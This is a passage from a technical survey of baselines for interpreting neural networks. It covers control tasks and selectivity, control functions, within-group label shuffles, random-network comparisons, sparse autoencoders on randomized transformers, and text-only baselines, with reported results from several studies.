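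The control task measures how easily a probe memorizes arbitrary labels, which limits how much of the real-task score memorization could explain. Selectivity does not remove the effect of memorization from that score, because a probe can do badly on random labels and still use word identity on the real task, where a word's most common tag is often correct.

Selectivity also depends on choices that barely affect accuracy. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the nonlinear probe's accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, left selectivity at 4.1. A single selectivity figure therefore depends on the researcher's choice of probe size, and a different size could have made nearly the same accuracy look much more or less convincing.

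Accuracy and selectivity can favour different probes. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, had an accuracy of 89.0% and a selectivity of 6.6. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer had a higher accuracy, 92.3%, but a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang thought that the bilinear probe might be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, so a researcher might still choose the nonlinear probe and tune it for selectivity.

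These selectivities can't be compared with those for part of speech, because the control labels for grammatical dependence are easier to learn. The control task randomly assigned each word one of three rules (point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last), whereas the part-of-speech control used 45 tags.

### What control accuracy depends on

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. If control accuracy reflected the probe alone, replacing GPT-2's trained weights with random ones would not change it. Li et al. tried a linear probe, a nonlinear probe, and a method that trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the input and reads the tag from the model's next-token prediction.

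| Method | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |

With random weights, control accuracy fell for all three methods, so it depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. It fell most for the prefix, to about the 6.6% that comes from always guessing the most common label. The prefix is the worst of the three methods by selectivity, but it learns almost nothing from a random network, which suggests the opposite. However, the prefix works through the network's own layers, which random weights also disable. The two ordinary probes, whose control accuracy fell by 13 and 24 points, are cleaner evidence that control accuracy depends on the hidden states.

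Hewitt and Liang's results show the same dependence. Their linear probe had a control accuracy of 71.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer, 65.2% on the second and 75.7% on an untrained network. They attributed the difference between layers to how easily a probe can identify the word. A layer can therefore gain selectivity by making words harder to identify, without encoding part of speech any better.

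The control also fails when the real label is a fixed property of the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes for how many times a given letter occurs in a word. Every occurrence of a word has the same count, so the real task has the same structure as a control task, and a probe could solve either by memorizing each word's label. The study instead trains and tests the probe on different words, so it can't succeed by recalling memorized labels.

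When the training and test sets contain different words, a control task no longer measures memorization, because the labels drawn for new words are unpredictable. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) probes for statistics of short word sequences, with different sequences in the two sets, and scores these probes by R². The control's R² is negative throughout, meaning that the control probe predicts worse than the average would, so subtracting it makes selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. For example, an R² of 0.6 with a control R² of −0.1 would give a selectivity of 0.7.

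The same study finds negative selectivity for two properties of sentence structure, the depth of a word in the grammatical tree and its distance from the word it depends on. The true labels vary with the sentence, while the random labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify, so the random labels are easier to predict. Selectivity for both properties rose steadily as the language model trained, so a negative value here doesn't mean that the network fails to encode structure.

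Recent papers also use "control task" for other procedures. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes it as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring repeated inputs to share a label, which would also cover a plain shuffle. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each multiple-choice question a fixed random answer from A to D. If each question appears only once, fixing its label makes no difference, because the question doesn't reappear in the test set. The study reports selectivity above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer and below 10 points at an intermediate position. If the control was at chance, these figures are just accuracy above chance and don't show how much the probe could memorize.

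### Changing the hidden states instead of the labels

The question behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks was whether a successful probe shows that the hidden states encode a property or has merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy because they define probing as estimating mutual information, and under that definition the two are the same.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions, which leave the labels alone and degrade the hidden state. Their main example replaces each hidden state h with a vector c(h) that depends only on the word and not on its sentence. The gain is the information lost by the replacement:

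gain = I(h;y) − I(c(h);y)

Because c(h) is a function of h, the score difference for exact mutual information equals the conditional gain I(h;y | c(h)), the information about y in the hidden state beyond what the word provides. Estimates of the two can differ, and can even be negative, because trained probes are imperfect.

BERT often failed to beat fastText on parts of speech, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that most words reveal their part of speech without context, which makes tagging a poor test of a network that processes context. For grammatical relations, BERT's hidden states held more information than the control in all eleven languages, but at most 12% more. A control task can't provide this comparison because it measures how well a probe learns random labels rather than how well the word alone predicts the real ones.

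*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) defended the dichotomy and argued that the two controls are equivalent. A probe's log loss on the real task is H(y|h) + e, where e is the amount by which the probe falls short of the best possible prediction. A low loss can therefore come from informative hidden states or from a probe that has learned the task well. On the control task, with labels c, the loss is H(c|h) + e′.

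1. Suppose the control labels are independent of the hidden state and have the same entropy as the real ones. Then H(c|h) = H(y).
2. The control loss minus the real loss is then I(h;y) + e′ − e, which is the mutual information plus an error.
3. The error is small if the probe falls short by similar amounts on both tasks. Pimentel and colleagues' estimate has an error of the same form.

The assumption in step 1 holds for a plain shuffle but not when each word has one fixed label. If the hidden state identifies the word, it also determines the word's control label, so H(c|h) is zero. The difference in losses becomes e′ − e − H(y|h), which mainly reflects the relative difficulty of the two tasks for the probe. The proof therefore doesn't show that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure the same thing as control functions.

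The experiments don't settle the matter either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz called this agreement high because the correlations between accuracy and log loss for the same control were similar, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. With correlations this low, researchers who used different criteria would often pick different probes.

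### Shuffling within groups

To test a particular nuisance variable, a researcher can group the examples by that variable and shuffle labels only within each group. The variable then predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicted the real ones, which neither a plain shuffle nor one random label per word ensures.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks with short prompts and 30 of 100 with long prompts. A probe that reads only prompt length ranks every short prompt above every long one. Of all pairs of one solved and one unsolved task, it orders 56.6% correctly and ties on 37.4%, for an AUROC of 0.566 + 0.374/2 = 0.75. Shuffling the labels across all tasks lowers the AUROC to about 0.50, so the margin between real and shuffled labels is 0.25. Shuffling them only within each length group leaves the AUROC at about 0.75, so the margin is zero.

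A probe that beats this control has found something beyond the grouping variable, but that could be another nuisance variable. The groups also have to be the right size. If they are very broad, the nuisance variable still varies within each group, and shuffling breaks part of its link to the labels. Shuffling changes nothing in groups with only one member, so no probe can beat the control.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, used a control of this kind for small networks that track how deeply brackets are nested. It swaps whole sequences of labels between strings, so each label keeps its position. Depth is zero before the first bracket and can grow only one step at a time, so position alone partly predicts it. The control probes had an accuracy of about 0.24, which is what position allows, while guessing evenly among the 11 possible depths gives 0.09. The real probes reached 1.00, so the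 choice between these baselines didn't matter here. Jiang calls this control selectivity, after Hewitt and Liang, although it measures the effect of position rather than the memorization of words.

### Two controls for chain-of-thought states

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both a fixed-label control and a within-group control. They saved the hidden state at each token of a language model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, and copied that state into a second run in which the model had to answer at once. The probe predicted whether the model then answered correctly. It did so for 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over 25 reasoning tasks.

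States from early in the reasoning had a higher success rate than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a state's position in the text and predicting that position's success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to check for this, holding out whole questions in every case.

The origin control gives each position one fixed random label, as a control task does for words. A probe can solve it only by recovering the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes, so a probe can solve it only by predicting those rates.

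| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The higher within-position selectivity is not stronger evidence than the origin selectivity. Position fully determines the labels in the origin control, so a probe that recovered position perfectly would reach an AUROC of 1. In the within-position control, knowing position helps only to the extent that success rates differ between positions. The within-position selectivity is the relevant figure for judging whether position explains the probe's performance, because position predicts the labels in that control as strongly as it predicts the real labels.

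Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, but it varied widely. On multi-step arithmetic with Llama, the probe scored 0.879 and the within-position control scored 0.699, so position could account for about half of the probe's lead over guessing. On causal judgement questions with Qwen, the probe scored only 0.524, and its selectivity of 0.042 was smaller than the variation between test folds.

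Mehrafarin and Konstas used only the within-position control to test transfer between tasks, because the origin control's random labels are unrelated from one task to the next. Probes trained on one task and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen. The controls reached 0.518 and 0.507, which suggests that position explains little of the transfer.

Question difficulty could still explain the probe's advantage over the control. Some questions may have many successful states and others few, and shuffling labels within each position removes that pattern. A probe that recognized easy questions would therefore beat the control. Shuffling labels among the states of each question would test this explanation, because it would keep each question's success rate.

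### A shuffled control as a unit of error

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) probes world models, networks that predict how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions, for physical quantities such as the position and velocity of a cart balancing a pole. Its "shuffled-target control" is a probe trained to predict shuffled values of a quantity from the simulator's true state, not from the network's hidden states. The paper then scores this probe against the real values.

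The shuffled values are unrelated to the input, so the control can do little better than predict a typical value every time. Its error mostly reflects how much the quantity varies. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider divide each probe's error by this control error, which lets them compare angles in degrees with speeds in metres per second. Probe errors were 0–7% of the control error for positions in most conditions and 3–22% for velocities.

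When two of the world models received a single image instead of three in a row, the velocity error rose to about 130% of the control. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and supplying the true velocities reduced the error to 1–2%. An error above 100% probably reflects overfitting, because the probe can fit accidental patterns in hundreds of hidden-state numbers, while the control has only five inputs for this environment. A control trained on the same hidden states would probably have overfitted too, which would bring the 130% closer to 100%. Sharing one control puts all the world models' errors on the same scale, but it doesn't measure how much the probe on each model overfits.

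## Random networks and untrained layers

A random-network baseline randomizes the network's weights but keeps the labels, which control tasks change. The difference between a probe's scores on the trained and untrained networks estimates what training contributed. Probes on untrained networks often score well, and small changes to the comparison can make the difference look negligible or large.

### Why an untrained network scores well

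A layer with random weights mixes its input but usually loses little of the information in it. Suppose a layer computes h = Wx, where W is a random matrix with at least as many rows as columns. Another matrix can almost always recover x from h, so every linear probe on x has a counterpart on h that makes the same predictions.

An untrained layer with a nonlinear step can even make information easier to extract. In the earlier toy case, where the target is 1 when two random bits a and b differ, a linear probe on the bits does no better than chance. We can add one untrained hidden unit with arbitrary weights, r = max(0, 0.5a + 0.8b − 0.6), which equals 0.7 when both bits are 1, 0.2 when only b is 1, and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum a + 1.8b − 4r then equals the target in all four cases, so a linear probe on a, b and r has an AUROC of 1.0. Almost any weights would work, as long as the unit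 is active for some inputs and inactive for others.

Networks that process text also combine information from different words. In a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, each hidden state depends on the earlier words even if the weights are random. A probe can therefore recover something about the context as well as the current word. Engineers have long used this property in reservoir computing, where they pass a signal through a fixed random network and train only the final readout.

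### What each baseline tests

Several other baselines resemble a random network but change something different.

| Baseline | What the researcher does | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Replaces the network's weights, then trains a probe | The input and the architecture are enough |
| Embedding layer (layer 0) | Trains a probe on the word vectors, before any context enters | The word alone is enough |
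| Random projection | Multiplies trained hidden states by a random matrix, then trains a probe | Any equally small set of numbers from the state would do |
| Random direction | Scores trained hidden states along a random vector | Almost any direction separates the classes |
| Untrained probe | Leaves the probe at its initial weights | The score doesn't depend on fitting the probe |

A random projection is a useful baseline only if it reduces the dimension of the hidden state h. If the random matrix R is square and invertible, a linear probe with weights w on h makes the same predictions as one with weights (Rᵀ)⁻¹w on Rh, so the two probes score the same whatever the network has learned. A smaller projection can test, for example, a claim that the target lies in ten particular dimensions, by comparing a probe on those dimensions with a probe on ten random combinations of the whole state.

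A random direction is a much weaker baseline than a random network. Suppose two classes lie three standard deviations apart along one direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions, with equal noise in every direction. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.98. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the probe's direction, so the classes are only 0.06 standard deviations apart along it and the AUROC is about 0.52. A linear probe with untrained weights is itself a random direction, so it is an equally weak baseline. Random directions are more useful as controls for interventions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses one this way, pushing hidden states along a random vector and comparing the effect with that of the probe's direction.

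A probe that beats the embedding layer has gained from context, but untrained layers also supply context, so the gain may not come from training. A network with random embeddings lacks whatever the trained word vectors contain. Some researchers therefore keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers above them, which is a stronger baseline. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) went further and trained only the embeddings of otherwise random transformers, to find out which functions the random layers already make available.

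### How much data the probe gets

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, compared recurrent networks with random weights to ones trained on language modelling, translation and other tasks. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 tags, and its supertag, from 1,327 labels that describe how the word combines with its neighbours. They trained the probes on all of the labelled sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1% (roughly 400 sentences).

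The table compares the best layer of the language model trained on the most text, an untrained network's best layer above the embeddings, and a rule that gives each word its most common label.

| Task and share of probe data | Trained | Untrained | Most common label | Trained minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 96.9% | 93.7% | 89.9% | 3.2 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 96.1% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 5.6 |
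| Part of speech, 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 20.3 |
| Supertag, 100% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 71.6% | 7.7 |
| Supertag, 10% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% | 13.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 83.9% | 60.9% | 62.3% | 23.0 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the untrained network is only 3.2 points behind the trained one when the probe is trained on all the data. With 1% of the data, it is 20.3 points behind and does worse than the simple rule. Zhang and Bowman proposed that a probe with plenty of examples can recover the neighbouring words from an untrained network's states and memorize which tags go with which combinations of words. A small training set contains too few combinations for this to work.

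The language model's lead in tagging can't come from a better record of the neighbouring words, since its record is worse than that of the untrained networks. Probes trained to name a word some positions away from the current one did better on the untrained networks than on any trained network.

A probe trained on 1% of the data measures how easily a simple procedure can learn the labels from the hidden states, while a probe trained on all of it gives a better idea of what can be learned from those states with many examples. Neither amount of data gives the true effect of training. A study that claims training makes syntax easier to extract should report both results, because together they show that a probe needs far fewer examples on the trained network than on the untrained one.

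The amount of probe training data determines whether one of the networks, the autoencoder, beats the untrained network. Zhang and Bowman trained autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input sentence, on 63 million sentences. With all the probe data, the best autoencoder reached 91.8% on parts of speech, 1.9 points below the untrained network. With 1% of the probe data, the best one reached 80.6%, 6.1 points above the untrained network.

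Results at the embedding layer also depend on the amount of data. With all the data, probes reached 90.2% on random word vectors and 90.6% on the language model's trained vectors, both close to the simple rule's 89.9%. A random vector identifies its word as well as a trained one does, so the probe can learn each word's usual tag from either. With 1% of the data, probes reached only 79.1% on the random vectors but 89.7% on the trained ones, because trained vectors let the probe generalize to words it hasn't seen. Probes on the untrained layers above the embeddings reached only 74.5%, probably because mixing in neighbouring words makes the current word harder to identify.

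Researchers can also use a random network to test claims about where a model stores information. Earlier work on translation models had found that the first layer encodes parts of speech better than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained networks (93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second), so the architecture alone can produce this order.

In other cases, training reverses the ranking of the architectures. *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations* (Reddy, 2026) trained three kinds of small recurrent network to memorize and repeat sequences, and measured how much of the hidden state's movement at each step is predictable from the current state. Before training, the share was 0.66 for the simplest design, the Elman network, and about 0.27 for the GRU and LSTM, two designs with gates that control what the network remembers. After training,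 it was 0.55 for the Elman network and about 0.94 for the other two. The untrained networks serve as the same kind of control here as in a probing study, although this measure is not a probe score, and they rule out the explanation that the gated designs have high values from the start.

### ELMo against an untrained network

Hewitt and Liang ran the same tests on the two contextual layers of ELMo and on an untrained network. The untrained network applied random recurrent layers to ELMo's own trained word vectors, so the comparison measures the effect of training the contextual layers only. These are the results of the linear probe for parts of speech:

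| Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

ELMo's second layer is 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network with a linear probe and 0.1 points less accurate with a nonlinear one, so judged by accuracy, training seems to have added almost nothing. The second layer is 10.8 points ahead on selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on labels assigned to words at random.

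Hewitt and Liang preferred the second measure. They argued that a probe on the second layer can't rely on word identity as much as a probe on the untrained network can, so its high accuracy must come from properties that emerged in training.

Of the 10.8-point advantage in selectivity, 0.3 points come from the real task and 10.5 from the control task. Almost all of the advantage therefore comes from the greater difficulty of memorizing arbitrary labels for words from the second layer, rather than from better tagging.

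A layer can gain selectivity by losing information. Suppose a language has four equally common words, two nouns and two verbs, and the real task is to tell nouns from verbs. If a layer identifies each word exactly, a probe scores 100% on both the real task and any control task, so selectivity is zero. If a second layer records only whether the word is a noun or a verb, the probe still scores 100% on the real task. But when the control task gives each word one of two random labels, the two nouns share a label only half the time, as do the two verbs, so the probe averages 75% and selectivity is 25 points. The second layer holds strictly less information than the first, and a fixed dictionary could have produced it.

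The second layer's selectivity therefore doesn't show that it contains new information about parts of speech. The scores do suggest that training preserved grammatical categories while discarding details of the individual words. A layer that lost information indiscriminately would probably get worse at both tasks, whereas ELMo's second layer lost 10.5 points on the control task and none on the real one. Some of the information about categories may already have been in the trained word vectors.

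Training can improve a probe's accuracy on grammar, but part-of-speech tagging leaves little room for improvement because an untrained network already reaches 96.3%. Accuracy alone shows a clear effect of training on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, where a bilinear probe reached 79.9% on the untrained network, 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 84.5% on its second.

Conditional probing could settle the part-of-speech question more directly, using the untrained network's states as the baseline features. A positive gain would show that the trained layer makes information usable that the untrained layer does not, even if the trained layer also discards word identity.

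### How the analysis method changes the verdict

The comparison can come out differently even when the labels and the network stay the same. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) studied how three speech-processing networks encode phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Two of the networks transcribed speech, and one matched spoken captions to images. Earlier probing studies had found phonemes in networks like these, but none of the studies that Chrupała and colleagues reviewed had reported results for an untrained version.

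They used linear probes and representational similarity analysis, which trains no classifier. It measures how similar the hidden states are for many pairs of recordings, does the same for the phonemes, and correlates the two sets of similarities. They applied both methods to single moments of a few milliseconds and to whole utterances, where they averaged the hidden states over time. To compare two utterances, they counted the edits needed to turn one phoneme transcription into the other and divided by the length of the longer transcription.

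On whole utterances, probing and similarity analysis both showed a clear difference between trained and untrained networks. On single moments, similarity analysis showed only weak correlations for trained and untrained networks alike, and the probe results for one of the networks differed only slightly between its trained and untrained versions. A researcher who used similarity analysis on single moments could therefore conclude that the network hardly encodes phonemes, while one who used a probe on the same moments could conclude that it encodes them but that training made little difference. With either method on whole utterances, training would appear to matter a great deal.

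A likely reason is that a short piece of sound already contains much information about which phoneme it belongs to, and an untrained layer preserves that information. Averaging the states over a whole utterance mixes the sounds together, and the phonemes can then be decoded only if the network represents each one consistently.

Chrupała and colleagues recommended always reporting results for an untrained network and using whole-utterance methods alongside others. They also favored methods that separate trained networks from untrained ones. That preference is reasonable when independent evidence shows that training changed the property being probed. Without such evidence, choosing a method because it separates the two makes a positive result nearly certain.

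### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same problem has come up with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break each hidden state into a sum of a few interpretable features, chosen from a list of thousands. To judge the features, researchers often have a language model describe each one from examples of text that activate it, then check how well the description predicts where else the feature is active.

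In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of them. One version used the weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without replacing the embeddings. The last control kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the input had no consistent structure.

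In many settings, features from the randomized networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. The control with inconsistent word vectors scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models than in larger ones. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores differ between trained and random single-layer transformers.

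Heap and colleagues used a simple model to show how this could happen. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz + e, where z lists concepts, only a few of which are present at a time, the columns of D are their directions, and e is noise. A random layer turns this into Wx = (WD)z + We. This changes the concepts' directions but not how rarely they are present, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. In further tests, the outputs of random networks with a nonlinear step looked even sparser than the inputs for some data. Heap and colleagues did not determine which of these effects explains their results on transformers.

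A different measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate the networks. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. It stayed lower in the randomized models, where features typically responded to one or a few tokens. But the control with inconsistent word vectors also had a high spread, so a high value is evidence of abstraction only when the features are also interpretable.

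The way a researcher randomizes the weights also matters. Networks whose random weights matched the trained weights in mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained network did. Heap and colleagues suggested that this is because training changes the size of the weights, which affects how signals grow from layer to layer. A researcher who compares a trained model with its starting weights may therefore credit training with differences that come from the scale of the weights.

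Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, used the starting weights in a similar test on the tenth layer of Pythia-1B. Their classification tasks included identifying a person's profession, the topic of a news article and the language of a text. Ordinary probes on the hidden states reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Guessing would give 50%, so the untrained network accounts for 34 of the trained model's 44 points above chance. This is plausible because a few words are often enough to identify the answer in tasks like these.

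The sparse autoencoders differed more clearly. Those fitted to the trained model did significantly better on most measures, while those fitted to the random model did about as well as, or worse than, individual hidden-state values used directly. When a language model described the features, the trained model did only slightly better.

The random model scored better on one measure, which tests whether removing the features most relevant to one class worsens the probe for that class but not the probes for other classes. Karvonen and colleagues warned against comparing the two models on this measure because the random model's probes start from a lower accuracy. That is a good reason for caution, but a lower start leaves less room to fall, so it doesn't obviously explain a higher score. Another possible explanation, suggested by Heap and colleagues' results, is that the random model's features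 mostly stand for single tokens, so removing the ones typical of one class should not affect the probes for other classes.

How much a trained network differs from a random one can also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study of chess by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In language, many concepts correspond to rare words, and a random network preserves information about those words. A chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces and may not be rare, so it is less likely to be recoverable from an untrained network.

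### Random parts inside a sparse autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model trained and randomizes parts of the autoencoder. These baselines test whether the autoencoder learned anything relevant, whereas a random network tests whether the language model did.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder determines how active each feature is. Its decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to reconstruct the hidden state. One baseline fixes the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixes the encoder's. A "soft-frozen" decoder can change during training, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

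The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
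| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but the scores they cite come from two different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained autoencoder, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on both tasks. The frozen decoder is 0.166 behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder is 0.126 behind on probing when the probe uses five features.

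Their own significance tests, which cover two language models and several types of autoencoder, also count against a general match between the versions. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature probes and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. With three runs per condition, the remaining comparisons are too imprecise to establish that the versions are equal.

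The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculated a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its 73,728 starting directions lies close enough to a given feature to align with it fully. But partial alignment is easy. Let r be a direction's random starting point and f a feature at right angles to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about every feature, so its good results are weak evidence that the measures reward randomness.

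The fully frozen decoder gives a better test, and its score of 0.692 for probes on one feature is reason for caution. For each concept, the procedure searches tens of thousands of features for the one that separates it best, and with that many candidates some will fit by chance. A baseline with the same number of random directions has as many opportunities for a chance fit. The trained autoencoder beats guessing, at 0.50, by 0.221, but it beats the frozen decoder by only 0.029.

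## Baselines built from the input alone

An input-only baseline of unlimited power could always match the probe, so researchers have to limit the baseline. They may give it only the length of the prompt, or give the whole prompt to a second language model. A probe that clearly outperforms the prompt-length baseline may do no better than the second language model.

### Five levels of strength

| Level | What the baseline receives | What it can miss |
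|---|---|---|
| Length or elapsed time | One number | Everything the input is about |
| Hand-made surface features | A short list of counts and yes-or-no flags | Any cue the researcher didn't list |
| Word counts | A weight for every word or short phrase | Meaning that depends on how words combine |
| Sentence embedding | A list of numbers in which a separate network summarizes the text | Details that the summary drops |
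| Independent language model | The full text, processed by a second large network | Very little, given enough training examples |

Word-count baselines usually use TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, it multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a prompt by log(N/n), where N is the number of prompts and n is the number that contain the word. With 1,000 prompts, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of zero, while a word that occurs once in a given prompt and in only 10 prompts overall gets log 100, about 4.6. A linear classifier then learns to predict the label from these weights.

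Di Cicco's study of code correctness used only the lowest level. Prompt length alone has an AUROC 0.157 above chance, but removing its linear effect from the hidden states lowers the probe's AUROC by only 0.039. The drop may be this small because the hidden states probably contain other signs of a hard task that overlap with length, and the probe can use those instead. Task difficulty could therefore still explain the probe's performance. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, which grades them as easy, medium or hard, so a baseline using those grades would be simple to add and probably a tougher test.

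More sophisticated baselines don't always score higher. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, probed four language models for the kind of thinking a question demands, using the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an education scheme that runs from remembering a fact to creating something new. Question length did not differ significantly between the levels (p = 0.053), so a length baseline would probably have scored close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. The probes reached about 90%. A baseline built from word counts reached 73%, while one built from sentence embeddings, a more sophisticated method, reached only 62%.

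The probes beat guessing by about 73 points, embeddings by about 28 and TF-IDF word counts by about 17. Word counts probably do better than embeddings because the levels go with particular verbs, such as "define" for remembering and "justify" for evaluating. TF-IDF gives each verb its own weight, whereas an embedding blends the verb with the topic of the question.

The ranking can also change with the test set. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four language models for whether a user's request would require an AI agent to get outside information, process that information, or change an external system, for example by making a booking. A prediction counted as correct only if it got all three right. One test set contained ordinary requests, and the other contained requests whose wording suggests a wrong label, such as a question that mentions a report called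 "Current Stock" but also supplies the number it asks for.

| Method | Ordinary requests (920) | Misleading wording (220) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes, range over four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

The sequence classifier was the strongest baseline on ordinary requests and the weakest on misleading ones. With misleading requests, the probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points to 20–24, which is good evidence that the probes depend less on surface wording than the baselines do. But Choo and colleagues designed these requests to mislead classifiers that use such wording, so we can infer little about ordinary requests from the wider lead.

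### Four baselines for Kazei's probes

Kazei fitted four text baselines, since a single one might be weak by accident, and compared each probe with the strongest. The 784 questions include 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts and 488 about events after the models' training cutoff. Kazei included the obscure questions because "before the cutoff" and "answered correctly" would otherwise be almost the same label. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the well-known questions, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about later events. It refused 147 questions, all about later events, and gave 402 wrong answers, which Kazei calls confabulations.

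One probe predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the model would answer correctly. A second probe, limited to the 549 refusals and confabulations, predicted with 89.4% accuracy which of the two the model would produce. The four baselines used word counts; surface features, such as the number of words and the year mentioned; those features plus the question's domain (science, history, culture or cinema); and all of these plus the difficulty category.

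| Baseline | Accuracy on correctness | Probe's lead | Accuracy on refusal | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 70.0% | 12.4 | 73.2% | 16.2 |
| Word counts | 76.7% | 5.7 | 82.0% | 7.4 |
| Surface features | 77.3% | 5.1 | 80.3% | 9.1 |
| Surface features and domain | 77.9% | 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.9 |
| Surface features, domain and category | 80.0% | 2.4 | 80.0% | 9.4 |

Both probes look successful when compared with always guessing the most common label. Against the strongest baseline, the correctness probe's lead is smaller than its standard deviation across test folds (3.1 points), while the refusal probe's lead is about four times its standard deviation (1.9 points). The refusal probe's lead grows to 9.6 points when only questions about later events are compared, so the probe isn't just detecting that a question is about something recent.

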